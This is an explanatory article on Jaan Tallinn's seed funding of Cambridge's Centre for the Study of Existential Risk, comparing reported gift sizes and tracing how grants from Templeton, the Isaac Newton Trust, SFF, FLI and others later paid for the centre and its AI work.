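# Jaan Tallinn's seed funding of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

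## What is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and how did it begin?

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is a research centre at Cambridge University whose staff study how humanity might go extinct or civilisation might collapse, and what could make either less likely. Three people founded it in 2012: Huw Price, a philosopher; Martin Rees, a cosmologist who was then Britain's Astronomer Royal; and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped build the internet phone service Skype. Tallinn paid for the centre's first activities.

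Tallinn, whose money started the centre, also invested in AI companies, first DeepMind and later Anthropic. AI is one of the dangers the centre warns about. His funding may tie the centre's AI work to the AI industry, or the centre may just have had a rich donor with strong opinions, as many university centres do.

### What the centre studies

An existential risk is one that could cause human extinction or permanently wreck humanity's prospects. The second half of that definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) recounts that in 2002 he proposed counting any outcome that would either destroy intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A collapse that millions survived would therefore count if humanity never recovered, whereas a terrible war or epidemic followed by recovery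 would not.

The word "potential" is awkward because someone has to decide which futures are worth having. Beard and Torres trace Bostrom's answer to two views that most people don't hold: that we should create as much well-being as possible, partly by creating more people, and that humans should use technology to outgrow their biology. *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), CSER's tenth-anniversary introduction to the subject, suggests that it might be best to distinguish extinction risk from existential risk. It also uses a broader term, global catastrophic risk, for disasters such as a large, sudden fall in the world's population or the failure of critical global systems.

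Before the centre had any researchers, its founders had settled on a narrower focus on risks from technology. In the New York Times essay *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, published in January 2013, Price (2013) defined existential risks roughly as catastrophic risks to our species that are "our fault", meaning that they arise from human technologies. This excluded asteroids and volcanic eruptions, which Price thought were better studied and probably less dangerous.

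The remit has widened since. CSER's *About us* lists biological risks, environmental risks, risks from AI and the management of extreme technological risk in general. The 2023 book even has a chapter on natural catastrophes. Some of the work is a long way from AI: the University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, a case study for the national assessment of university research, describes a climate workshop at the Vatican and a parliamentary group for future generations. (Universities write these case studies to impress assessors, so they're a better guide to what a centre did than to how much it mattered.)

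CSER is now part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which launched in 2023. The institute has two other research centres, the Centre for Human-Inspired AI and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. CSER launched the Leverhulme Centre in 2016 as a £10 million, ten-year project on AI.

### How Tallinn came to the subject

Tallinn was worried about AI well before he became involved with Cambridge. He has a background in physics, first used computers as a schoolboy in Soviet Estonia, and later developed Skype's back end. After eBay bought Skype in 2005, he sold his shares and looked for something else to do.

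According to *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, a 2018 profile in Popular Science, in 2007 Tallinn came across an online essay called "Staring into the Singularity". Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was a self-taught theorist who predicted that human civilisation would end once machines surpassed the human intellect. Yudkowsky had written more than a thousand articles and blog posts. Tallinn wrote a program to collect them, sort them by date and format them for his phone, then spent most of a year reading them.

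Convinced, Tallinn emailed Yudkowsky to offer help, and the two talked for four hours in a café in Millbrae, California. Afterwards Tallinn wrote a $5,000 cheque to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), the non-profit where Yudkowsky worked. By 2018 Tallinn had given it more than $600,000.

Neither DeepMind nor Anthropic existed in 2007, so Tallinn's worry can't have come from his shares in them, though the shares could have affected what he did about it later.

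### A taxi in Copenhagen

Price met Tallinn in the summer of 2011. He was moving from the University of Sydney, where he held a chair in philosophy and directed the Centre for Time, to Cambridge, where he became Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy that October. They shared a taxi in Copenhagen, and Price asked what Tallinn was working on. Tallinn said, among other things, that he spent a lot of his time trying to improve humanity's odds against AI. He put his own chance of dying in an AI accident as high as his chance of dying of heart disease or cancer. In the account Price gave the University of Cambridge for its announcement of the centre, Tallinn thought AI was more likely than either to kill him, though only in his "pessimistic moments".

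Price doesn't say what had brought them to Copenhagen, but it was probably a conference of FQXi, an institute that funds research on the foundations of physics. Backreaction's *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), a blog post from 31 August, records that Tallinn had spoken there the day before. It also gives a fair idea of how scientists reacted to such ideas at the time. The blogger thought that AI would take much longer than Tallinn believed, expected that a truly intelligent species would see no reason to wipe out humans, and admitted to "not taking this very seriously".

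Price took it more seriously, largely because of who was talking. He had heard of the idea that a machine might improve itself faster and faster until it far surpassed people, but he had never met anyone from the software business who found it so pressing. But in the 2013 essay he wrote that he hadn't yet seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn was in the taxi, and he made a more modest argument of his own.

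The argument is roughly that human intelligence evolved under tight constraints. A brain has to fit through the birth canal, run on very little energy and evolve from earlier brains. Human intelligence has hardly changed for many thousands of years, and it is why humans dominate other species. Machines work under quite different constraints, so technology may produce something that does what our brains do, but much faster and better. Humans would then lose the advantage that has kept them dominant.

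Price answered the objection that machines will never really think by saying that we should ask what intelligence does. A machine that could never write philosophy might still control its environment far better than we do, and that control would endanger us. Another objection was that AI had so far failed to live up to its hype. Price replied that the brain is physical, so once we understand how it works, we should be able, at least in principle, to do the same artificially. He granted that biology might already have reached some sort of maximum, or that copying it might be beyond us for the foreseeable future.

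This argument gives no date or probability, so it supports little more than concern. Price thought he needed neither, and borrowed Tallinn's comparison to seat belts, which people wear even when the risk of an accident is low.

Tallinn first influenced the centre through persuasion. Before it had an office, Price called AI the case "that got me into this business". If Tallinn shaped what CSER worries about, he began doing so in conversation, so his later funding would show only part of his influence.

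### From a lecture to an announcement

Price already knew Martin Rees, who had similar fears and was Master of Trinity College, Cambridge, and a former president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. Rees had joined the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament as a student, and in the 1980s he took part in the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discuss how to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons. In his 2003 book *Our Final Century*, he put civilisation's chance of surviving the next hundred years at about 50%. Beard and Torres think this estimate has little scientific value, but credit the book with drawing public and scholarly attention to the subject. Rees worried mostly about biotechnology. Price thought he could be "a kind of catalyst" between Rees and Tallinn and their circles.

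On 1 February 2012, Tallinn gave a lecture at Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, which brings researchers together with policymakers. *The Intelligence Stairway* (Loveless, 2012) summarises the lecture. The "stairway" is a series of agents that have controlled the Earth's future, each of which creates the agent that replaces it. Self-replicating genetic material came first, then evolution acted on it and produced humans. Human technology is now taking over from evolution as the main force shaping the future. Tallinn argued that artificial general intelligence, a machine able to take charge of its own development, lies just ahead and will end human control.

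Tallinn thought such a machine would most likely appear by accident, from a bug in somebody's program, and guessed that about 300 people in the world might be able to create one. He didn't claim to know how probable this was, only that the probability was above zero and therefore deserved attention. That argument is weak on its own, because the same could be said of almost any disaster. It also needs the premise that the loss would be enormous, which Tallinn plainly held. Before CSER existed, he was already calling in Cambridge for policy to regulate against such accidents.

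Plans for a centre took shape that spring. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) recalls telling Rees that some of the topics they had in mind seemed "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said that this was why the project mattered, because serious risks might be going unexamined due to their reputation. From then on, the founders meant CSER to counter this. They would lend the reputations of Cambridge and their distinguished supporters to neglected subjects, to help find out which ones deserved real attention and which could safely stay on the fringes.

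Tallinn described the problem similarly at an anniversary panel (CSER, 2021), saying that in 2011 the field had lacked funding, talent and reputation. He could help directly with funding, but for reputation he needed people like Price and Rees, and an institution like Cambridge. He also said that the founders had brought three different visions: a centre close to the British government, one that would give the topic more impact in the world, and one for in-depth academic research.

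In August 2012 Price and Tallinn published *AI — Can we keep it in the box?* (CSER, 2012). They compare AI to a suspicious package and ask whether people can do anything now to make sure it isn't a bomb. The university's announcement on 25 November mentioned biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change, but it was mostly about AI, and so was the press coverage. Hui (2012) began the Associated Press report *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* by asking whether computers could take over the world.

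Both texts described the centre as "proposed", and Hui reported that it would launch the following year. Cambridge now dates its founding to November 2012, while CSER held its tenth-anniversary panel in 2021, counting from the taxi ride. At the time of the announcement, there was no physical centre and no long-term funding.

### Paying for a university centre

British universities pay for research in three main ways. Core funds are the university's own income, from sources such as tuition fees, general government funding and endowments, and typically support permanent posts and buildings. Research grants pay for a specific project over a set period, and funders award them after assessing a written proposal. Philanthropic gifts come from people or foundations that want no commercial return, and usually come with fewer required deliverables than grants.

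A new centre with no students and no track record will struggle to get either of the first two. Someone has to write the grant proposals, and a gift can pay that person's salary until a grant arrives.

*Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, an August 2013 post by the centre's acting manager, describes CSER's first months. Price had approached the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford, about raising money together. In January 2013 they applied to the European Research Council for a grant to fund a five-year research programme. By August the application had survived two rounds, with a final decision due at the end of the year. The manager was also following up "promising leads in industry, private and philanthropic funding", so the centre was open to company money from the start.

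Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) agreed in 2013 to host CSER and provide logistical support. CSER found advisers, including Stephen Hawking, more easily than money. The post also thanks members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Beard and Torres go further and list CSER among the centres that the movement helped to found. Their account differs from the usual one, which credits three men and begins with a taxi ride.

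CSER's first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, almost three years after the announcement, once the Templeton World Charity Foundation had agreed to give a large grant for a project on extreme technological risk. The centre grew quickly with this funding, and *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016) reports that it went from one researcher to eight within a year. Until the grant, CSER needed money that didn't depend on an assessed proposal, and it started with a seed gift from Tallinn, which Popular Science put at close to $200,000.

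## How much did Jaan Tallinn give at the start, and what did it pay for?

In April 2014 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was managing CSER, put Tallinn's initial seed funding at £60,000, or about $100,000, so Popular Science's figure is probably too high for the seed gift alone.

The lower figure comes from *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014), Nick Beckstead's notes from a call about how much more money CSER and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) could use. Beckstead was a research fellow at FHI, and Ó hÉigeartaigh helped to run both organisations. Beckstead warned that he might have judged them too leniently, but this seems unlikely to have affected the figure he recorded for the gift.

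The £60,000 figure is the better one because it comes from the person who was spending the money, while he was spending it. Popular Science printed its figure years later, in the Winter 2018 issue, and didn't explain where it came from. The magazine's phrase, an "initial outlay of close to $200,000", could mean a single payment or everything Tallinn spent on getting the centre going. The magazine ties the outlay to the founding in 2012 but doesn't say when Tallinn paid. It is clear only that CSER was using his money by August 2013. The University of Cambridge's fundraising page, *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*, mentions only a "generous donation".

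Both figures could be right if Tallinn gave more than once. By April 2014 CSER had received another £24,000 and a promise of £50,000 a year, which it expected to last for three years. Beckstead doesn't say who gave or promised this money. If Tallinn made the promise, the seed gift plus one year's payment would come to £110,000, or a little over $180,000, which a journalist might well call close to $200,000. This is a guess, and the sums may match by accident. If it is right, Tallinn's early commitment was at least £210,000; otherwise he gave £60,000 and somebody else promised about £150,000.

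Even the larger sum wouldn't have run a research centre for long. At FHI, one researcher cost around £55,000 a year for salary, pension, office rent and other essentials, or £77,000 with travel, conferences and a share of the support staff. On those figures, Tallinn's £60,000 would have paid for one researcher for about a year. FHI, with 12 staff and a budget of about £700,000, would have spent that much in about a month.

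### What the £60,000 paid for

According to Ó hÉigeartaigh's August 2013 update, Tallinn's gift was paying to set up the centre and would cover a lecture series, workshops, public outreach, and staff time for writing grant proposals and raising funds. It also paid FHI for part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's working time. FHI could use that money to hire part-time staff, who would take over some of his work there and help with CSER's. CSER didn't use the gift to hire a researcher.

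By the following April the gift was also paying for the senior academics' travel on CSER business, some help with the website and a little administrative support in Cambridge. Ó hÉigeartaigh had been spending 30% of his time on CSER. If he cost about as much as an FHI researcher, 30% of his time would come to roughly £16,500 a year, so it was probably one of the biggest expenses. The three founders had other full-time jobs. Some of the £60,000 was still unspent.

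Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that the centre's top priority was to raise enough money to start research. The next was to build its network, partly by adding influential people to its advisory boards. So the seed gift mostly paid for seeking other money and making CSER an organisation that others would fund.

Tallinn's seed funding paid for some public activity. CSER (2014) reported that more than 300 people came to its first public lecture, on 26 February 2014, which it held with the Cambridge branches of two effective altruism groups. The speakers were Price, Rees and Tallinn, the centre's main donor. Rees was organising two workshops on emerging technologies for senior scientists and policymakers.

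*Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden, 2015) described a centre that still had no physical home in April 2015 and worked mainly by bringing experts together. The German government's scientific attaché had approached it in October 2013, and a joint meeting on existential risk followed in September 2014. In March 2015 CSER started a monthly seminar with a debate about experiments that had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, calculated that each year of such work in one laboratory was equivalent to causing at least 2,000 deaths, because an escape, though unlikely, could kill more than a billion people. Derek Smith of Cambridge, who had worked on one of the original studies, replied that scientists need to know which mutations are dangerous to judge whether to spend millions preparing for a natural pandemic.

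Little of the £60,000 can have been left by then, so other donors may have paid for the seminar. It is still a good example of what CSER could do without its own researchers, and it was about Rees's main worry rather than Tallinn's.

### The search for a research grant

The centre made its most ambitious bid in January 2013, when it applied with FHI to the European Research Council, the European Union's main funder of basic research. The proposal, "A New Science of Existential Risk", named Price, Rees, Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta as its leaders. The grant would have paid for a full-time director, eight or nine postdoctoral researchers, a project manager and an administrator. Ó hÉigeartaigh put the cost at around £5 million, more than 80 times Tallinn's seed gift.

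The council rejected the proposal in the final round. Ó hÉigeartaigh gave his explanation in the comments under *Update on establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, the online forum LessWrong's copy of the August 2013 post. He wrote that reviewers had ranked the proposal very highly, but that it had always been a long shot because the applicants were asking for a lot of money for something that wasn't a traditional academic discipline.

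Ó hÉigeartaigh also described a bid to Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council, which CSER probably submitted in autumn 2013, as highly ranked but unsuccessful. At least one smaller application failed too. In 2014 he helped a would-be postdoctoral researcher apply to a funder he didn't name for money to study the extreme risks of sulphate aerosol geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere.

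These descriptions deserve some caution, because unsuccessful applicants tend to mention how highly reviewers ranked them, and CSER was still trying to attract donors. But the European bid got through two rounds, so the reviewers can't have thought the subject was absurd. CSER had difficulty because it wanted a grant to help turn existential risk into an academic field, and funders are more comfortable paying for established fields.

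Some of the work on the failed bids proved useful. Dasgupta joined the group through the European proposal, and when CSER finally advertised for researchers in 2015, one of the projects on offer was with him. Writing a research proposal means deciding what to study and who will do it, so fundraising and research overlap more than they appear to in a budget. Tallinn's gift paid for some of the planning behind the research posts, though not for the posts themselves.

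After the rejections, CSER turned to private foundations. In April 2014 it was preparing a £1.5 million application to a major one, and expected a decision that November. Another foundation had expressed interest but typically paid only half the cost of a project. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought CSER might cover the other half of the first year's costs with seed funding and donations. A small gift can help bring in a much larger one by paying someone to write the application, with any remainder going towards the applicant's share of the costs.

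Gifts also had a practical advantage over public grants, at least at Oxford. A research council grant for a researcher at FHI had to cover the full cost to the university, including overheads, which made the post considerably more expensive. FHI could usually get this requirement waived when a philanthropist was paying.

### Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz

While CSER was waiting for a grant, it found two more donors, Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz. CSER announced in an undated notice that they would build on Tallinn's seed funding. The notice must be from after the European rejection and is probably from early 2014. Tallinn seems to have been CSER's only donor until then.

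Wage worked in finance and gave to the causes his own research suggested were the most important. He belonged to 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organisation that gives career advice, and had helped found The Life You Can Save, a charity that encourages people to give to the global poor. Elenowitz was managing director of Golden Seeds, a New York fund that invests in young companies, and chaired the advisory council of Yale's institute for entrepreneurs. She already had a connection to Cambridge through its fundraising office.

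CSER didn't announce how much Wage or Elenowitz gave. It said that over the next year the money would support workshops and lectures, grant-writing and fundraising, building a research network, and dealing with the media. This list is nearly the same as the one for Tallinn's gift, and neither includes a researcher. The extra £24,000 that Beckstead noted in April 2014 allowed Ó hÉigeartaigh to move to Cambridge and work on CSER four days a week. It probably came from Wage and Elenowitz, since the timing fits. If so, Tallinn had provided about 70% of the money that CSER had received by then.

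Going by CSER's descriptions of their jobs, neither Wage nor Elenowitz worked for an AI company. They look like ordinary donors who were helping a new organisation through its early period. Wage came from the effective altruism movement, so part of CSER's early money came from a community that already took existential risk seriously. Elenowitz seems to have come to CSER through Cambridge.

The promised £50,000 a year was the first money meant for research. CSER wanted to spend it on a postdoctoral researcher but estimated that it needed another £20,000 a year. Ó hÉigeartaigh wasn't very excited about this, because he thought one researcher working for a few years would be a poor test of the whole idea. He wanted a full-time coordinator and at least a couple of researchers. He estimated that running the centre properly for a three-year pilot, with a director and four researchers, would cost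 between £1.5 million and £2 million. Tallinn's £60,000 was 3% to 4% of that.

### Why didn't the founders pay for it themselves?

One LessWrong reader thought it "a little bit strange" that the organisers couldn't put in some of their own money or work as volunteers. The reader complained that the result was more fighting for funds than against existential risks, and saw the same problem at other organisations in the field, though Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written the most notable work on the subject without any visible funding.

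Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that the founders were already giving both. Price and Rees were spending a lot of time recruiting advisers, meeting funders, writing applications and dealing with the university. Tallinn had given the seed funding, was making introductions and talking to the media, and had helped design the website. Ó hÉigeartaigh was trying to get him to stop working on the website because he thought Tallinn had better things to do. Bostrom did have funding, from the Oxford Martin School, a research institute within the University of Oxford.

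Ó hÉigeartaigh gave two reasons for seeking outside funding. The first was that Price and Rees weren't rich enough to fund a research centre, and Tallinn was also supporting the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), FHI and other organisations. The second was that a centre with outside money, particularly from respected academic funders, "probably looks more reputable" than one that relies mainly on its organisers.

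The reader had a point about where the effort was going, since CSER's manager said a few months later that finding money was its top priority. But the point about reputation is a good answer. The founders had set up CSER to make an odd-sounding subject respectable, and if it had depended on money from Tallinn, the founder most worried about AI, it would have looked like his personal campaign. Even so, when CSER advertised for researchers on LessWrong in 2015, one potential applicant hesitated because the centre was new and had "sort of unconventional funding" and a very broad mission.

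Ó hÉigeartaigh was talking about how the funding would look and didn't discuss whether a founder's money might affect what the centre studied. Outside grants help with that too, because research councils have proposals reviewed by people with no stake in the project, who can reject them, as CSER had found out. Tallinn's gift didn't have to pass such a review.

Tallinn could probably have afforded to give more. According to Popular Science, by 2018 he had given more than $310,000 to FHI and the $600,000 or more to MIRI, and was spreading his money among 11 organisations with different approaches to AI safety. At about $100,000, CSER's seed gift was a sixth of MIRI's total and a third of FHI's. Using the magazine's own figure for the gift, it was a third of MIRI's total and nearly two thirds of FHI's. These comparisons are rough, because the MIRI and FHI totals cover many years and CSER's figure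 covers only the start. They do suggest that CSER was one of several projects Tallinn was backing, and that it did not get the most.

CSER also got help from organisations that Tallinn funded. FHI staff worked on CSER's grant applications, and MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, gave advice and offered some of MIRI's volunteers. This was arguably indirect support from Tallinn, though only to a small degree in FHI's case, because more than 80% of FHI's money in 2014 came from academic and industry funders, through two large projects, and its biggest private donation came from someone else.

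### The first research posts

Ó hÉigeartaigh became CSER's executive director in October 2014. The following spring he told Hebden that people were wrong to think Cambridge would fund a centre just because it had famous names attached. By then he had raised enough from grants and individual donors to pay for three postdoctoral researchers.

On 22 March 2015 CSER (2015) advertised for up to four postdoctoral researchers to work on a project called "Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk". Applicants could choose the work with Dasgupta, a project on spotting new risks early or one on responsible innovation, or they could propose their own. CSER could offer this choice because some of its money had few conditions attached. In *Postdoctoral research positions at CSER (Cambridge, UK)*, Ó hÉigeartaigh explained that grants were paying for specific projects, but that the centre was also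 "in the lucky position" of having less constrained funding for posts. He expected later job adverts to be much narrower, as grants came to determine whom the centre needed to hire.

It isn't clear who provided the flexible money. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Curriculum Vitae* values the whole project at £0.8 million from "combined funding sources", which it doesn't list. Donors are more likely than research councils to give money with few conditions, so Tallinn, Wage, Elenowitz or whoever had promised the £50,000 a year may have contributed. The project was already more than 13 times the size of Tallinn's seed gift. A larger one began on 1 October 2015 with $2,744,668 from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, according to its *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*.

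## Did the centre still depend on Tallinn once grants arrived?

The centre as a whole did not depend on Tallinn once grants arrived. After September 2015, most of the funding with published amounts came from funders with no known tie to him. It is harder to judge whether CSER's AI work depended on him, because the largest AI grant went to a separate centre and he is one of the few donors known to have given to CSER's own AI programme.

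### Templeton takes over

The first Templeton grant came to about $915,000 a year for three years. That was about 27 times Tallinn's seed gift if the gift was £60,000, as Ó hÉigeartaigh reported, or about 14 times if it was nearly $200,000, as Popular Science reported. Tallinn's gift was therefore roughly 3.5% to 7% of the two combined.

The centre grew to eight researchers with the Templeton grant, so Templeton had replaced Tallinn as its main funder. CSER still depended on a main funder, but Templeton had agreed to fund a particular project with an end date, and Tallinn had no obvious say over whether it would fund another.

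AI remained prominent in the new project as one of its two main examples, alongside biotechnology. According to the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Price's team would begin with a rough model of what it takes to study and manage extreme technological risks, try out parts of it, and learn from the failures. New technologies might let a few people do catastrophic harm, and AI might remove that power from human control altogether. Tallinn had been saying much the same since before the centre existed, but the foundation, rather than Tallinn, was now paying for the research.

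That grant ended in September 2018. The foundation's second grant began in December 2019 and ran for three years, with Rees as director. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Science of Global Risk* lists it at $1,606,435, or about $535,000 a year, roughly 40% less than the first.

The new project also had a different subject, "global risk", and its examples were pandemics, biodiversity loss and the malicious use of AI. The researchers planned to forecast such risks and model how they interact, design policies for managing them, and find people in government and industry who would use the results. The resulting papers include work on climate change, population growth and AI in farming. These topics were closer to Rees's interests than to Tallinn's, and the people working on advanced AI probably had to find more of their money elsewhere.

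### Becoming an established centre

Before the first Templeton grant ran out, CSER had found a funder inside Cambridge. In March 2018 the Isaac Newton Trust, which supports research at the university, agreed to give £668,145 over five years towards the centre's salaries. That was more than the trust gave to all the other projects it approved at the same meeting put together. (Most of those were small grants for things like microscopes and a few months of a scientist's pay.)

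Tallinn's funding comes to about £134,000 a year. This would have paid for two researchers and part of a third at the Future of Humanity Institute's 2014 rate per researcher. It wasn't enough to run CSER, but it was meant for salaries, which short project grants can't pay for long.

The trust usually requires recipients to find matching funds, normally from outside the university. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes, CSER's two senior managers at the time, say in *Fundraising Success* that philanthropists and foundations provided the match. In this notice, probably written in late 2019 or soon after, they describe the centre as moving from a "start-up" to an established part of the university. They thank ten funders by name for supporting its work from 2019 to 2024. Seven of these are Templeton, the Isaac Newton Trust, the Hauser-Raspe, Blavatnik and Grantham foundations, the donor Luke Ding, and the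 venture firm Ahren Innovation Capital. The other three, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), had all received money from Tallinn.

Tallinn isn't named, although he could be among the "other generous benefactors" whom they also thank. Counting the named benefactors would make CSER look more independent of him than it was, but at least two of the three also had other money, so it would be wrong to attribute all their support to him.

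Because of the matching requirement, even a small donation helped to secure money from the trust if CSER counted it towards the match. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes don't say which donors provided the match or how much it came to, so it is unclear whether Tallinn's money did this.

### Tallinn's money through other organisations

The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects and assesses applications, then recommends grants to donors, who provide the money. It started in 2019 with about $2 million from BERI, a Californian non-profit that works with university research groups. Tallinn had given BERI this money.

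The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) made its first two grants to CSER, of $40,000 and $50,000, in the second half of 2019. SFF lists their source as its own donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the account holder recommends donations, so a search of the list for Tallinn's name would miss them. But because SFF had begun that year with his money, he almost certainly paid for most or all of both grants.

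The $90,000 arrived at a useful time, since the first Templeton grant had ended the year before and the second didn't begin until December 2019. It was for general support, so CSER could spend it on whatever it needed. It could have paid for roughly one researcher for a year, which would have helped with a gap but could hardly have kept a centre of that size open. Money from the Isaac Newton Trust was also available in the same period.

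From 2020, SFF lists Tallinn himself as the source. He gave $20,000 that year for BERI's collaboration with CSER. In 2021 he gave $37,000 for the same purpose and $145,000 directly to CSER, a total of $182,000. If Templeton and the Isaac Newton Trust spread their payments evenly, they contributed about $535,000 and $184,000 a year respectively. Tallinn would then have provided around a fifth of the money from those three sources in 2021, and a smaller share of CSER's total income, because it had other donors.

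Tallinn was giving far more elsewhere. In the 2021 round that included CSER, he gave about $9.5 million in total, of which the centre and its BERI collaboration got 2%. BERI's collaboration with the Future of Humanity Institute alone got $478,000.

Some of his other grants that year went to projects close to CSER. The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, which Cambridge mentions in its account of the centre's achievements, got $171,000, more than CSER did. Another $1 million went to David Krueger's research group at Cambridge, which was part of an engineering laboratory rather than CSER. Tallinn therefore gave much more to Cambridge for work on AI than he gave to CSER.

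CSER thanks BERI as a funder but doesn't publish an amount. Tallinn's donations had paid for BERI's programme of grants to organisations, so any grant CSER received from that programme was probably his money. But BERI had other supporters, so its spending on CSER can't all be counted as Tallinn's. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, gave BERI $150,000 to help it establish new collaborations.

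SFF's list shows only one grant to CSER or its AI programme from 2022 to 2026, made in 2024 for AI. Tallinn was still funding other groups through SFF, which in 2026 recommended grants to more than 100 projects, including the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, which does similar work. CSER may not have applied in the other years, or it may have applied and failed.

### The Future of Life Institute's million

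The largest grant that could make CSER look dependent on Tallinn is $1 million from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which he co-founded. According to FLI's grant summary, *University of Cambridge* (2023), its support let CSER fund a director's post for five years. Matthew Connelly took the job in July 2023. The summary also states that CSER couldn't have recruited a director, or one of Connelly's calibre, without FLI.

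The claim that Tallinn paid for the director's post is believable, although people writing about a donor's generosity tend to overstate it. A million dollars over five years is $200,000 a year, about what a senior academic might cost a university, including pension and overheads. A director also has more influence over a centre than any single researcher. If Tallinn did pay for the post, that would matter more than all his SFF grants combined.

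FLI doesn't say where the money came from. In 2019 and 2020 SFF recommended grants to FLI of $377,000 from Tallinn and $253,000 from the donor-advised fund started with his money. These total $630,000, which is less than the grant to CSER, and FLI received them at least two and a half years earlier for its general running costs, so they can't have paid for the whole post and may have paid for none of it.

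There is also good evidence that FLI had plenty of other money by then. In the second half of 2023, it gave about $1.5 million to four projects as one of the funders in SFF's round. SFF lists FLI and Tallinn as separate sources, even when both gave to the same project. An organisation that still relied on Tallinn would have little reason to give money away alongside him. So the director's post made CSER dependent on an organisation that Tallinn had helped to found, but probably not on Tallinn's own money.

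The grant summary doesn't suggest that AI was the main purpose either. The 2022 work it mentions includes papers on catastrophic climate change and huge volcanic eruptions, and advice to governments on pandemics, nuclear risks and AI.

### Who paid for the AI work?

CSER's biggest success in raising money for AI research led to a separate organisation. In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, agreed to give £10 million over ten years to what became the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) explains in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* that the proposal came out of CSER, but the new centre would be independent and collaborate with it.

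Cambridge led the project, with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. The £10 million would create about ten postdoctoral posts across several of these universities, so Cambridge could not spend all of it on itself. Besides catastrophic risk and superintelligence, CSER's main AI subjects, the new centre would study topics such as autonomous weapons and different kinds of intelligence.

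Tallinn has a distant connection to this grant. His seed gift had paid for part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time when CSER was getting started, and Ó hÉigeartaigh helped to develop the proposal while he was running CSER. The gift may therefore have helped to bring in a grant more than 150 times its size. Even if it did, the Leverhulme Centre did not depend on Tallinn once it existed, because it had ten years of funding from a charity that had chosen the proposal through its own call for "bold, disruptive thinking".

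In the same article, Ó hÉigeartaigh mentions another collaboration, the Strategic AI Research Centre, which Oxford and Cambridge were setting up with a grant from an FLI programme funded by Elon Musk.

By the time of the fundraising notice, Ó hÉigeartaigh had become CSER's co-director and was leading a programme called AI: Futures and Responsibility, while Catherine Rhodes ran the centre. CSER and the Leverhulme Centre run the programme together, so its funding is hard to assign to one or the other. If a Leverhulme Centre researcher wrote a paper with someone at CSER, the Leverhulme Trust had helped pay for CSER's AI work without giving CSER any money.

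Tallinn gave the programme $280,000 in 2024. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists him as the source, the University of Cambridge as the recipient and general support as the purpose. The programme's leaders were therefore free, at least formally, to choose how to spend the money. The grant nearly equals the $292,000 total of all SFF grants to CSER and its BERI collaboration from 2019 to 2021. It would probably pay for two or three researchers for a year, so it could easily determine whether a small programme keeps its staff.

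In 2024, Tallinn gave a further $16,000 to Haydn Belfield, who had worked at CSER, to top up a scholarship for research on governing dangerous technologies, including AI. The money went to Belfield personally, so it doesn't count as income for the centre.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations from many people in the effective altruism movement, made one much smaller grant for AI work. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) records $6,917 for a research assistant to work with Jess Whittlestone and Shahar Avin at CSER. Even this grant may be linked to Tallinn, because Bergal, Habryka and colleagues report in *July 2021* that the fund had received $675,000 from him through SFF since its previous report. The timing suggests that his money arrived too late to pay for the assistant, but donors in this field often give to one another's funds, so even ten grants from ten such funds might come from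 only a few people.

### A permanent professorship

CSER's most recent large gift came through Rees. His friend Carl Feinberg, an American investor who made his fortune in software, has endowed the Rees Feinberg Professorship of Global Risk at the centre. The university invests the gift and pays for the post from the returns, so the post can last indefinitely. The University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation* describes the sum only as "multi-million-dollar".

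Feinberg mentions "AI run amok" among his worries, along with pandemics, nuclear confrontations and climate change, but his own example is a flood or solar flare that takes out a region's electric grid. He seems to be interested in the full range of risks CSER studies, and the professorship isn't specifically for AI.

Rees called the gift a step towards making CSER a permanent part of the university, which implies that CSER isn't permanent yet. Connelly helped to arrange the gift but left before his five years were up. His successor, the political scientist S. M. Amadae, hopes the gift will attract others of the same size. The University of Cambridge's *Spotlight on cultivation*, part of a review of its fundraising, presents the gift as a model of how academics and fundraisers should work together. So CSER still needs donors in 2026, but it has found a large one without Tallinn's help.

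The Leverhulme Centre's funding may be less secure. It opened in 2016 with a ten-year grant, which should now be at or near its end. If nothing of similar size replaces the grant, gifts like Tallinn's will make up a larger share of the funding for AI work at Cambridge, even if he gives no more than before.

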